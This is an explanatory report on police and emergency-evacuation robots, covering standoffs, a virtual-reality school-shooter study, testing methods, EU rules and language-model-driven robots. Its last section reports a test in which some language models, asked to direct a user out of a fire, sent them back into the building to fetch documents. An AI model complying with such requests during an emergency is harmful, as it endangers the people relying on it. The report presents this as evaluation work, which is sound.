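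The plan is already behind schedule. *Home Team Humanoid Robots to be Deployed by Mid-2027* (Sun, 2025) had reported that the robots could start work by mid-2027. People would control them remotely at first, then supervise them as they began to act autonomously from 2029. The earlier plan also included firefighting and search and rescue, which could bring robots into contact with frightened people. If a humanoid were teleoperated, those people might also not know whether they were dealing with a machine or with the firefighter controlling it.

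### Testing a robot's body on the street

These deployments are not enough to conclude that uniformed humanoids work and cone-shaped robots do not. Hangzhou's robots also had a clearer job than Dublin's, a rule for people to follow and a direct link to the police. People's Daily reports that people asked them for help more than 2,000 times in the first eight weeks, but the robots were new and some of that interest may fade. People who trust the police may be more willing to obey a robot in police uniform, while people who already feel watched may see the same uniform as a threat. A comparison between Hangzhou and New York would mix these differences with the difference in shape.

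Hangzhou could use equipment it already has to separate the effect of the robot's uniform from that of its body. At the same junctions, the city could alternate between a robot in its police cap and vest, the same robot without them, and a plain post with a camera and loudspeaker. All three should give the same warning in the same voice, and the consequences of ignoring it should be the same. The main measure would be the share of people who correct the violation after the first reminder. The robots already issue up to three reminders before they report someone, so their software must be able to detect whether a person has complied, but no one appears to have published those figures.

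Such a trial could detect much smaller effects than the laboratory experiments could. If the shares who comply with two versions are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of warnings needed from each for an 80% chance of finding the difference is roughly

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Each version would need to give about 1,470 warnings to distinguish 60% from 65%. Even at the slower rate of May and June, the Hangzhou robots gave that many in less than four days. A fair trial would take longer, because the same commuters pass a junction every day and their responses are not independent. The city should rotate the three versions through several junctions for a few months and record whether an officer was in sight at each warning. Running the trial that long would also let the novelty wear off.

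## Sending robots into armed standoffs and shootings

Police can't rotate different robots through armed standoffs to compare them, as a city could at road junctions, so the evidence on how armed people react to robots comes from a few incident records, mostly written by police, and one simulated shooting.

### What a police robot does in a standoff

Police usually first use a robot to carry a camera into a house or yard where someone may be waiting with a gun, so that officers know where the person is before they go in. Some robots can also open doors, drag a weapon out of reach, deliver a phone, or carry a loudspeaker and microphone for negotiators. A robot may also distract the person or draw gunfire that might otherwise hit an officer. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* cites a 2007 trial in which a police tactical unit kept a robot with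 a camera and siren for five months and judged it suitable for hostage negotiation. The officers' judgment does not show how suspects responded to the robot.

Bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s. Many now have Spot, the four-legged robot that the New York police gave up and later bought again. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that more than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot by November 2025, according to its maker, Boston Dynamics. The Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two, including accessories. Police want Spot for its legs, which can climb stairs and cross debris that stops robots on tracks or wheels.

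Spot can carry out some routine inspections by itself, but in a standoff an officer controls it with a tablet. Somebody whose house is surrounded by armoured vehicles knows that the police are controlling the robot, whereas participants in the obedience and evacuation experiments could often believe that a robot with a hidden operator was acting alone.

### The robot shot in Massachusetts

On 6 March 2024, police in Barnstable, Massachusetts, answered a call about a man holding his mother at knifepoint. Officers got the family out through a window, but the man stayed inside and fired at a tactical team's armoured vehicle. Negotiators and a mental health clinician could not persuade him to come out, according to the Barnstable Police Department (2024).

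*MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (Massachusetts State Police, 2024) reports that troopers brought a Spot and two PackBots, which are smaller robots on tracks. Trooper John Ragosa drove Spot through the top two floors and then into the basement, where the man came out of a bedroom with a rifle and knocked the robot over. As the man went up the stairs, Ragosa had the robot right itself and walked it up behind him. The man, apparently surprised, knocked it down again and shot it three times, disabling it. He then fired at one of the PackBots and missed.

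The two police forces disagree about how the standoff ended, but neither reported that the man surrendered to a robot. According to the State Police, officers put tear gas into the house and he surrendered soon afterwards. In an account published that evening, the Barnstable police wrote that he stayed inside after officers used a form of pepper spray, and left only when an armoured vehicle with a demolition tool forced him out.

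The Barnstable police had hoped the robot would help locate the man and convince him to come out, but it only located him. The arrest caused no injuries, and Boston Dynamics said it was relieved that its robot was the only casualty, according to Fortune's *Robot dog company celebrates its first shooting* (2024).

The man attacked both a legged robot and a tracked one, and he had already been shooting at the officers' vehicle, so his hostility was probably towards the police rather than a dog-like shape. Ragosa told Kelly that the man was "stunned", but nobody has published the man's own account. The shape may explain his surprise, since few people expect a machine they have knocked over to get up and follow them upstairs.

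### What the Los Angeles records show

Los Angeles keeps a more systematic record, because the City Council made public reports a condition of accepting a donated Spot. NBC Los Angeles' *LAPD reports 2 more uses of its robotic dog* covers the first three uses, all in 2023. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025) lists four more between July 2024 and June 2025. In two of the seven uses, nobody was there to react to the robot, because one building was empty and police had already arrested the suspect in the other. In the remaining five, a suspect was still at the scene.

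| Date | What Spot did | How the standoff ended |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Dragged weapons away from a wounded man | Police arrested him |
| October 2023 | Watched from a hallway during negotiations with a man who had fired shots | Police arrested him after using chemical agents |
| November 2023 | Stood between a man on a bus and his gun | He surrendered |
| December 2024 | Searched an apartment for a man wanted for an assault with a sword | He emerged during the search and police arrested him |
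| February 2025 | Searched around a shed | The man came out with a pistol and fled, and police arrested him later |

All five incidents ended in an arrest, but the arrests should not all be counted as surrenders to a robot. The man in the August 2023 incident was already wounded. Spot was useful there because it could reach his guns after an older wheeled robot had failed to, according to ABC7's *A look at the new high tech policing tools LAPD is using*. The bus standoff lasted about two hours, and NBC Los Angeles mentioned reports that the man might have fallen asleep. Police said they used the robot there mainly to get a closer look at him.

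The December 2024 search comes closest to a surrender. The man had apparently climbed through a window into a neighbour's apartment. Spot's thermal camera picked up a possible heat source under a pile of belongings in a bedroom closet, and he came out during the search. He may have been afraid of the robot or simply realised that officers had found him. A camera on a pole could have had the same effect if officers could have got one into the closet.

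In February 2025, the man in the shed came out after talking with the police, but he was still armed and ran away. In their account, the police do not say whether officers spoke to him through the robot. The Los Angeles reports mostly cover who approved each use and how well the robot performed. To judge compliance, a reader would also need to know whether each person saw the robot, what the operator told them through it and how long they took to respond.

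### Killing by robot, and the rules that followed

In July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers. After a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiations, police sent a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge towards him and detonated the charge, killing him. Government Fleet reports that Rafael Mandelman, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, described this in 2022 as the only case on record of a police robot killing someone.

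The Dallas killing was a use of force and provides no evidence about whether people obey robots. Police used the robot to deliver explosives, so its looks mattered only if they affected whether the gunman let it approach. But the killing may affect how other people respond to police robots. Someone who knows about Dallas and sees a bomb-disposal robot approaching can't tell whether it is carrying a telephone or a bomb, so they have a reason to shoot at it whatever its shape.

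San Francisco considered allowing the same tactic. On 29 November 2022, its supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy under which robots could carry explosive charges to breach a building or to "incapacitate or disorient" a dangerous person. The San Francisco Police Department acknowledged in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that such a charge could kill. It called the tactic a last resort that only three senior officials could authorise, and said it had no plans to fit robots with guns.

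A week later, after protests, the supervisors reversed their decision. They voted unanimously to ban lethal use of robots for the time being and sent the question back to a committee, according to the Los Angeles Times (2022). The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* now states: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." On 30 June 2026, the supervisors voted 11 to 0 to let the police keep using their existing equipment (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, 2026).

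San Francisco's rule doesn't settle whether robots may use weapons that are less likely to kill, such as tear gas, and authorities disagree about this in the two states that have debated it most. California's legislature passed a ban on weaponised robots in 2024 without a "no" vote, according to ACLU California Action (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024) that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to deliver "less-lethal force" that drives armed suspects into the open. When the Los Angeles City Council approved the police robot Spot in May 2023, LAPD's *“QUGV” Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (2023) ruled out fitting it with weapons, including less-lethal ones.

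The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would go further than the policies in either Californian city. It counts chemical irritants as weapons and bans robots that carry them. Police could still use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone's life is in imminent danger. The bill also bans anyone, including the police, from using a robot to physically restrain a person. The state's House of Representatives passed it 155 to 1, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). On 16 July 2026 it was still with a Senate committee, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, and the formal session was due to end on 31 July.

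The bill's public reports would be less useful than they could be, because police would have to file them only for robots carrying a weapon or a disrupter, a device for disabling bombs. Police would not have to report a deployment of an unarmed Spot, like the one in Barnstable.

### Robots against a simulated school shooter

Police robots usually arrive after a standoff has begun, but most of the harm in a school shooting happens before officers get there. In October 2025, Christopher McClurg and Alan Wagner published a virtual-reality study of whether robots already in a school, such as cleaning machines, could slow an attacker. Wagner had previously studied robots that guide people in evacuations, but these robots had to hinder someone who would never willingly cooperate. The simulated robots had waving, LED-lit arms based on those of evacuation robots.

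The researchers asked 150 men from a university (average age 23.5) to play the attacker in a virtual replica of Columbine High School. Each sat in a swivel chair, wearing a headset and using hand controllers and shoe attachments to move through the building. After practicing and touring the school, he had five minutes from his first shot to shoot as many computer-controlled students and staff as he could. When the characters became alarmed, 75% hid and 25% ran for an exit.

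Two robots, one on each floor, could move 30% faster than the participant walked. In the "aggressive" conditions, a robot used a machine-learning model to predict where he would be in five seconds and raced to that spot. In the "passive" condition, it followed him at a distance of five metres. The robots gave no signals, used lights and a siren, or used lights, a siren and puffs of smoke once a second. The researchers counted victims and tracked how much of the time each man looked at a robot.

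| Condition (30 men in each) | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, no signals | 32.1 |
| Aggressive, lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Aggressive, lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |
| Passive, lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |

The most effective robots reduced the number of victims by 46.6%. The table also makes it possible to divide that reduction of 16.4 victims between the parts of the design:

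3.1 (the robot's body and movement) + 2.9 (lights and siren) + 10.4 (smoke) = 16.4.

Smoke accounts for 63% of the reduction in victims. A robot that only got in the way reduced the number of victims by about three on average. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from 11 fewer victims to 4 more, so a moving body alone may have no effect. Adding lights and a siren made no significant difference either (p = 0.39), but adding smoke did, even after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.021).

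The robots with smoke probably succeeded because the attacker couldn't see whom to shoot. They did not succeed by holding his attention, since men looked at the aggressive robot with smoke 10.1% of the time, about as much as at the robot with no signals (9.6%). Smoke from ceiling dispensers might therefore work as well, but the study didn't test this. A robot's advantage would be that it can bring the smoke to the attacker. Robots with smoke that raced ahead of him led to six fewer victims than those that followed behind, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.094 before correction and 0.47 after).

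The paper describes the men who faced no robot as a control group from an earlier study in one place and as part of this study in another. If they came from the earlier study, the men were not randomly assigned to face a robot or not, and some of the 46.6% could reflect differences in recruitment. The finding about smoke is more reliable because it comes from comparing groups that all faced robots. When the researchers pooled all the robot groups and compared them with the men who faced no robot, the difference was no longer significant after correction (p = 0.057).

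### Whether students can stand in for attackers

McClurg and Wagner defend role-playing partly on the grounds that most school shooters are dead or in prison and can't be recruited. They also note that their participants matched past attackers in sex and average age, and rated how seriously they took the task at 4.35 out of 5. Official investigations describe many attackers as calm and deliberate, and in an earlier study they found that role-players and real attackers were statistically equivalent in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims.

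That makes the students a reasonable model of how an attacker moves through a school when nothing obstructs him, but not of how he would react to a robot, because the historical attackers never met one. Participants also had a reason to ignore the robot that a real attacker wouldn't have, since the researchers had told them three times to shoot as many people as possible. They couldn't die, and the study measured obstruction but not whether participants gave up, so it can't show whether a robot would make anyone surrender.

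The results for smoke should carry over to a real attack better than those for lights and the robot's presence. Thick smoke blocks an attacker's view as much as a student's. Whether a flashing robot distracts someone depends much more on his state of mind, so the weak results for lights and presence might underestimate or overestimate their effect in a real attack.

A real attacker could also learn to ignore the robot or destroy it, which McClurg and Wagner leave to later research. The man in Barnstable disabled a Spot with three shots. The simulated robots had perfect sensors and no delays. Smoke might slow pupils trying to escape, and a false alarm could send a robot charging at a child. No one appears to have repeated the experiment. There may also be legal obstacles, since a Massachusetts school would need to know whether a device that blinds people with smoke counts as a weapon under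 the proposed law.

### Whether a robot calms a standoff or makes force easier

Police argue that a robot calms a standoff because it has no life to protect. An officer who meets an armed man in a basement may have to shoot within a second, but a robot's operator can wait. Lieutenant Ruben Lopez, who led the Los Angeles police tactical team, told USC Story Space that the robot's whole purpose was to de-escalate.

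There is good evidence for the first part of this argument, that robots reduce the danger to officers. In Barnstable, the three bullets hit a robot, though without it the team might have stayed outside and used gas sooner. The evidence that police then use less force is much weaker. San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records seven uses of small throwable robots to locate suspects and "further de-escalate incidents", with no injuries. With so few uses, the true injury rate could be as high as 41%. The department also describes its 31 uses of flash-bang grenades that year as de-escalation without injury, so its use of the word doesn't show that robots calmed anyone. Officers used gas or pepper spray despite having a robot in Barnstable and in one of the Los Angeles standoffs.

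Opponents argue that robots frighten people and make force easier to use. An activist told USC Story Space that she feared police would use a robot dog to gun people down. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Kelly that people's unease is more than a psychological quirk and that overusing robots would further dehumanise the police. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more worried that people would become too comfortable, because calling the machine a dog makes police technology seem friendly. These are reasonable concerns about public trust, but they don't show how suspects behave.

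The Dallas case and Newsom's veto message show that police have used robots to apply force, but not that they used more force than they would have without robots, since officers in Dallas had already exchanged fire with the gunman for 45 minutes. Either side would need a comparison of similar standoffs with and without a robot, and no one appears to have published one. Both sides could be right, because distance lets an operator hold fire but also makes it less risky to order an attack.

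Calo supports using robots in situations that police have specified in writing beforehand. The rules should also cover what the robot may carry, because a person in a barricaded room has to decide quickly what an approaching robot is there to do. The operator can help by immediately saying that the robot is unarmed and that a police officer is speaking through it, then telling the person what to do next. People are more likely to believe the robot is unarmed in a city that has publicly banned weapons on its robots and kept to the ban.

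## Testing a robot with people and deciding whether to deploy it

Building managers can test an evacuation robot on people like those who will use it. Wagner recommends starting with large simulations, which can cover many variables, then running a few realistic physical experiments on the variables that seem to matter most. A full programme would have four stages: online simulation, virtual reality, a staged physical emergency and supervised use. Testers should fix whatever they can in the early stages, when mistakes cost less and are less dangerous.

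### From a screen to a working building

Online simulation is best for comparing many versions of a robot. Researchers can recruit a large and varied pool of participants through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, and can add sirens, smoke and explosions to a simulator at little cost. At this stage they can learn which signals people misread and which situations most affect people's choices. They can't use the results to predict how many people would follow the robot in a real fire, because earlier simulated and physical experiments gave very different figures.

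Virtual reality makes the emergency more convincing without putting anyone in a smoky corridor. Wagner and colleagues designed a virtual tour in 2022 in which the robot makes navigation errors before the emergency begins. The tour's uneventful first part gets participants used to walking in the virtual buildings and leads them to expect that nothing will go wrong. Participants answer the same survey questions on a virtual tablet before and after the emergency.

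In the version with an armed attacker, the robot leads the participant to a room to hide. After a minute it asks them to look out of the door, then makes another navigation error and heads back towards where the attacker left the building. The robot thus makes a mistake during the emergency, unlike in the main smoke experiment at Georgia Tech. The system records where participants walk and look, how wide their pupils are and how tightly they grip the controls, which may indicate anxiety. Researchers can check whether someone saw an exit sign before following the robot past it. They can also run the same emergency without a robot to see how many people get out by themselves.

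People may behave differently in a real building than in a simulation. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people worked with patrolling robots to protect computer servers from intruders. Half did this on a university campus and half in a virtual copy of it, shown on a screen without a headset. Trust scores and performance did not differ significantly between the groups. But people on the real campus mostly stayed in a monitoring room, and one called the robots "glorified security cameras". People in the virtual version more often patrolled and described the robots as assistants.

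With 14 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it doesn't show that trust was the same across the groups. The researchers who sorted the participants' comments also knew which group each person was in. The study still gives testers a reason for caution, because people in a virtual test might rate a robot as they would in person but go somewhere different.

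Testers should use a staged physical emergency to check the few results on which the decision to deploy depends. It can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as glare on a screen, a noisy alarm or a heavy door. The participants should include older people, wheelchair users and people who don't speak the local language. In at least some trials, the robot should run its own software, because a test in which a hidden operator controls the robot can't show how often it would choose the right exit on its own.

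In supervised use, the robot works in the building while trained staff watch it and can switch it off. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a report on an industry panel, advises treating readiness for deployment as a separate milestone from a working prototype. It gives the example of software that learns from high-resolution simulated images and then fails with a lower-resolution camera. Over months of daily operation, staff could discover flat batteries, outdated maps and false alarms, but they would learn little about how people behave in a fire, because most buildings will not have one in that time.

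Wagner suggests starting with simple robots that move to a nearby junction and point. They might clean floors the rest of the time. He also recommends testing the robots periodically, typically once a year, as with other emergency equipment. Managers should repeat the relevant tests sooner if an exit closes or the manufacturer updates the software.

### How much testers may conceal

A sham emergency must surprise participants to be realistic, but they can consent properly only if they know what they are agreeing to. Wagner notes that participants could be at risk if they panic. An institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people, must also approve the experiment.

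*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) discusses a further problem with consent, which is that people may respond socially to a robot even when they know it is a machine. Information alone may therefore not enable them to resist its influence. The paper is about users of social robots, not research participants, but the same concern applies to a volunteer who has signed a consent form and then feels unable to refuse a robot.

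Researchers can disclose that a robot makes mistakes without revealing when. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), a researcher told participants that the robot was still learning a reasoning task and might get answers wrong. Participants received no feedback on its accuracy, and the researcher debriefed them at the end. A consent form for an evacuation test could likewise warn participants about alarms, artificial smoke and a robot that may be wrong. This warning might make people more careful than they would be in a real fire, so the test could underestimate overtrust.

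Virtual reality needs less deception because participants know the fire is not real, even if they don't know that one is coming. In a physical test, every route should be safe, including the one the robot wrongly recommends. Testers should exclude people whom smoke or a frightening scene could harm, keep a staff member within reach and let participants stop immediately if they want to. They should explain the deception immediately afterwards and allow participants to withdraw their data. Telling participants that their child is missing would make the test more realistic, but the distress would be hard to justify.

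### Recording where people go

Wagner reports that recordings of evacuees' movements often conflict with what they say about their own behaviour. His group mapped the routes of 60 people in a simulation with a crowd and found that some set off towards the robot's exit, then turned to follow the crowd. If the group had only counted who reached each exit, these people would have been indistinguishable from those who never considered following the robot. The map shows that the robot persuaded them at first, so a designer could work on keeping them following it rather than on catching their attention.

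Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, recommend measuring people's behaviour as well as their ratings of a robot, because the two often don't match. One of their examples is a home-robot experiment in which people rated a faulty robot as less trustworthy but still obeyed it. They suggest recording how often people intervene, override a robot or avoid it unnecessarily.

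Testers of an evacuation robot should record when each person sets off, which way they first turn, where they stop and whether they turn back. They also need questionnaires to find out why people acted as they did. If one person followed the robot because it seemed well informed and another because they thought the study required it, their recorded movements would be the same. Testers should give out the questionnaires before they reveal the study's purpose.

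### Including wrong directions and other guides

Every stage that measures whether people follow the robot should include trials in which it gives a wrong direction during the emergency. In virtual reality, it can point towards a corridor with visible flames. In a real building, it can point to a storeroom where a staff member is waiting, with a marked exit nearby. The trials should include visible errors, to test whether people respond to evidence that contradicts the robot, and hidden errors, to measure how many people it would mislead without such evidence.

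Testers should also compare the robot with a lit sign, a recorded voice and a human guide. All four should give the same directions at the same junction, correct in some trials and wrong in others. The smoke experiment lacked these comparisons, so it could not show whether the robot's body made people more likely to obey.

The eight groups in this design don't all need to be large at every stage. Suppose 75% of people follow the robot when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. By the approximate formula for comparing two proportions, about nine people per group would be enough to detect the difference, though 20 would be safer because the formula is unreliable for small groups. If 75% followed the robot and 65% followed the sign, testers would need about 325 people per group. They should therefore compare the guides online or in virtual reality, and use the physical test mainly to compare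 right and wrong directions.

### Calculating whether the robot would help

A robot that many people follow could still do more harm than good. Let *p* be the chance that the robot's direction is right, *q* the share of people who would get out safely without it, and *f* the share who follow it. Assume that followers get out if and only if the robot is right, and that people who ignore it get out at rate *q* either way.

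If people follow equally often whether the robot is right or wrong, the share who get out with the robot in place is *fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*. Subtracting *q*, the share who would have got out anyway, gives the change in safe exits:

*f*(*p* − *q*).

For illustration, suppose *f* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.80. If the robot is right 95% of the time, the change is 0.75 × 0.15, a gain of about 11 percentage points. If it is right 70% of the time, the change is 0.75 × (−0.10), a loss of 7.5 points. Making the less accurate robot more persuasive would increase the loss.

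Now let the share who follow depend on whether the robot is right. The robot saves followers who would otherwise not have got out, and costs the lives of followers who would have. The change becomes

*p* × *f*(right) × (1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*) × *f*(wrong) × *q*.

Suppose 75% of people still follow the less reliable robot when it is right, but only 20% follow it when it is wrong. The change is then 0.105 − 0.048, a gain of about 6 points. The gain comes from people rejecting most of the robot's mistakes, since its accuracy has not changed. With these values of *p* and *q*, the robot would do more harm than good if more than about 44% of people followed it when it was wrong.

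A robot can cause a rare disaster even if it helps more people escape on average. In a hypothetical building with 200 people, 75% follow the robot with 95% accuracy whether it is right or wrong. When it is right, about 30 more people get out of a fire than would have without it, but when it is wrong, about 120 fewer do. The average is still a gain of 22 or 23 people per fire, but managers and residents may reasonably reject a small chance of so large a loss.

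If a sign that receives the same information as the robot attracts 70% of people, it produces a gain of 10.5 points, less than one point below the robot's. In the building with 200 people, the robot would save one or two more people per fire than the sign. The robot's cost and the risk of a breakdown might outweigh that benefit.

Managers also need enough tests to estimate *p*. If a robot gives the right direction in all of its first 15 independent tests, the lower limit of the exact 95% confidence interval for *p* is 78%, which is below the 80% who would get out without the robot. Raising that limit to 95% would take 72 tests in a row without an error. The tests should include failed sensors, blocked exits and thick smoke, because a robot that performs perfectly in a clear corridor may fail in a fire.

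The assumptions are crude. Some people who follow a robot the wrong way will notice the danger and turn back, which makes its mistakes less harmful. But Wagner warns that evacuees may wait for a robot before they leave, and a robot in a narrow corridor may delay people who ignore it. Either problem would reduce the share of non-followers who get out. A trial with no robot in the building can measure *q*, and comparing it with the share of non-followers who get out when the robot is present would show this reduction.

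### Wagner's principles and the problem of authority

In 2021, Wagner proposed five principles for designing evacuation robots, which he called aspirations open to refinement. Each one suggests something to test.

| Principle | What Wagner means by it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | The robot must not misdirect people, block them or slow them by attracting interest | Compare safe exits with and without the robot, including when it is wrong |
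| Communicate understandably with as diverse a population as possible | People should understand it whatever their age, language or disability | Ask varied participants what its signals mean, at a distance and while distracted |
| Be authoritative | Lights, forceful gestures and commands should encourage people to comply | Measure whether these raise following more when it is right than when it is wrong |
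| Attract attention but keep interactions minimal | People should notice the robot, then leave without stopping to talk or stare | Time how long people spend beside it |
| Evacuate as many people as possible, as quickly as possible, when the situation demands it | A fire calls for a quick exit, but a school shooting may require people to shelter | Count who reaches safety and how long they take |

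Giving a robot more authority can cause harm, because people who obey it without question will also obey it when it is wrong. Suppose beacon lights and commands increase the share of people who follow it from 75% to 90% when it is right, and from 20% to 50% when it is wrong. If *q* is still 80%, the effect of these features depends on how often the robot is right.

| Chance that the robot is right | Gain without the added authority | Gain with the added authority |
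|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.7 points | 0.6 points |
| 95% | 13.5 points | 15.1 points |

These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest that designers should establish that a robot is accurate before they make it commanding. Wagner's first principle supports this order, because he would allow deployment only where developers can reasonably guarantee that the robot will do no harm. No robot can meet that standard if it means that nobody ever follows a wrong direction, so managers should decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and who must agree to it.

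Wagner considers it ethical for a robot to demand that people leave, since it is trying to save lives. He thinks threats are probably unethical, and so is the general use of lies or exaggeration to gain compliance. His group's experiment on explanations used an untrue claim to know the closest exit, which would be unethical by this standard. He accepts that a robot might withhold some information, as first responders sometimes do when they don't tell an evacuee that a relative has died.

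### What European rules and robot standards require

As of December 2026, neither the EU's main laws on AI and machinery nor robot safety standards appear to require manufacturers to test whether people follow a robot when it is wrong. The nearest provision is in the EU AI Act's stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some AI safety components in products and critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing these systems to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. That awareness could help a warden at a control panel, but the article does not require tests with evacuees.

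The high-risk rules do not yet apply. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). It did so partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

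Robots may fall into a further gap because they are machines. Ståhl and Romani write in their opinion piece, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), that the amendment removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the separate Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani argue that voluntary standards can't replace legal protection in the meantime. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's guide for importers, *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026).

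Two other parts of the AI Act already apply. A ban on harmful manipulation and deception by AI took effect in February 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required that people be told when they are interacting with AI. The postponement did not affect this requirement, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. A robot that talks to evacuees may therefore have to make clear that it is not a person, but people can still trust a robot too much when they know it is a machine.

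Robot safety standards mainly address physical injury. Pagliarani and colleagues note that industrial standards limit the force and pressure a robot may apply to each part of the body. Since 2025, the International Organization for Standardization has been developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance, including two-legged humanoids. A robot that falls during an evacuation could block the corridor. Neither contact limits nor balance requirements would prevent a robot from sending people towards a fire.

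Li and colleagues report that many standards predate machines that learn, which leaves companies unsure what evidence of safety is acceptable. Without waiting for new standards, a building's owner could use the purchase contract to require the manufacturer to report how often the robot was right in realistic tests, and what share of people followed it when it was right and when it was wrong.

### Matching appearance to ability

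Product rules barely cover whether a robot looks more capable than it is. Pagliarani and colleagues propose that designers match a robot's appearance and manner to its actual role and abilities rather than aim for as much trust as possible. They object to home robots with large eyes and soft surfaces, which people associate with kindness, and to armoured humanoids, which people associate with competence. People may trust either kind of robot before they have seen it do anything.

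For an evacuation robot, this would rule out a misleading fire department logo, as well as eyes that seem to look around if the robot has no camera. A plain machine that looks like a floor cleaner but receives live information from every smoke detector in the building can mislead people in the opposite direction, by seeming less capable than it is.

To measure the mismatch, testers could show people the robot, ask how many times out of 100 it would point to a safe exit, and subtract its measured score from their guess. If people guess 95 and the robot scores 70, its appearance has led them to overestimate it by 25 points. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend reporting overestimates and underestimates separately because they have different consequences. Averaging the two together would conceal the problem if half the participants guessed far too high and half far too low.

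Testers should also find out whether people distinguish between a robot's abilities, which Pagliarani and colleagues call "specificity". In their example, a person who sees a robot grasp objects reliably assumes it will also hand them over safely. Someone who has followed an evacuation robot to a meeting room might likewise assume that it can locate a fire. Testers could have the robot guide visitors reliably but often fail to find exits, then check whether people notice the difference.

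Two of the paper's other proposals would teach people what a robot can and can't do before they rely on it. One is a first session in which people see the robot reach its limits. Staff and residents could watch an evacuation robot lose its connection to the alarm system during a drill, then practise leaving without it. The other is a set of signals for robots' abilities and limits, as standard as traffic signals. The same light could mean "this robot has no current fire information" on every make of robot. These signals may be more useful for visitors, who would not have had the first session.

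These proposals are reasonable, but the paper presents a framework and reports no experiment testing them. A standard signal could also fail if people never learn it or if smoke hides it. Testers should check that the signal makes people less likely to follow a robot that is wrong without also discouraging them from following a working one.

### When a language model speaks through the robot

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could let a robot answer questions and give directions in many languages, which would help with Wagner's second principle. But people may stop to ask questions, which could make it harder to keep interactions short. Designers can check a fixed recording for errors in advance, but they can't check every answer a language model might give. The model could produce a false reason for going the wrong way, and evacuees may find it convincing.

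Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, tested how five models choose a direction in a fire. Each model read a description of what lay ahead, behind, left and right, then picked a direction. In the easy version, all five chose the exit in all 100 runs. The hard version added that the user had important thesis materials elsewhere in the building.

| Model | Correct in the hard version, out of 100 runs |
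|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46 |

In 32 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the user to fetch the documents. In one run it chose a server room, which was not in the description. Real evacuees may also tell a robot about a laptop, a pet or a child they have left behind, so a model that complies with such requests could send them back into danger.

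If an evacuation robot were right only 67% of the time and 75% of people followed it, the earlier calculation would give a loss of about 10 points. This illustrates how serious such an error rate would be, but it doesn't predict how a real robot would perform. The researchers ran one written prompt 100 times, with no robot or evacuees, so the scores measure how consistently each model handled that prompt rather than how well it would handle 100 different fires. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

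The Gemini result still matters to managers because the newer version did worse than the older one on the same prompt. An update that improves a model in general could make it less safe in an evacuation, so managers should repeat the emergency tests before they install a new version, even if the robot's body and other software stay the same.

A robot also needs to recognise when not to give directions. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) introduces a test that mixes ordinary navigation tasks with instructions that could lead to risky actions. It argues that researchers should judge a robot partly by how reliably it recognises when it should not act. The test uses a static indoor environment without faulty sensors or changing conditions, both of which are likely in a fire. Testers of an evacuation robot should add cases where the smoke detectors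 give conflicting readings or the map shows a door that no longer exists, and should require the robot to refer people to the exit signs in those cases.

No one appears to have published an evacuation experiment comparing a robot that speaks through a language model with the same robot playing fixed messages. Such an experiment should test what happens when the robot gives wrong directions, because fluent answers could keep people following it when a short recording would have made them suspicious. Until there are results, it is safer to let the building's alarm system and a tested route planner choose the exit. The language model can translate approved messages before an emergency, with a person checking the translations, but it should not be able to change the route at an evacuee's request.
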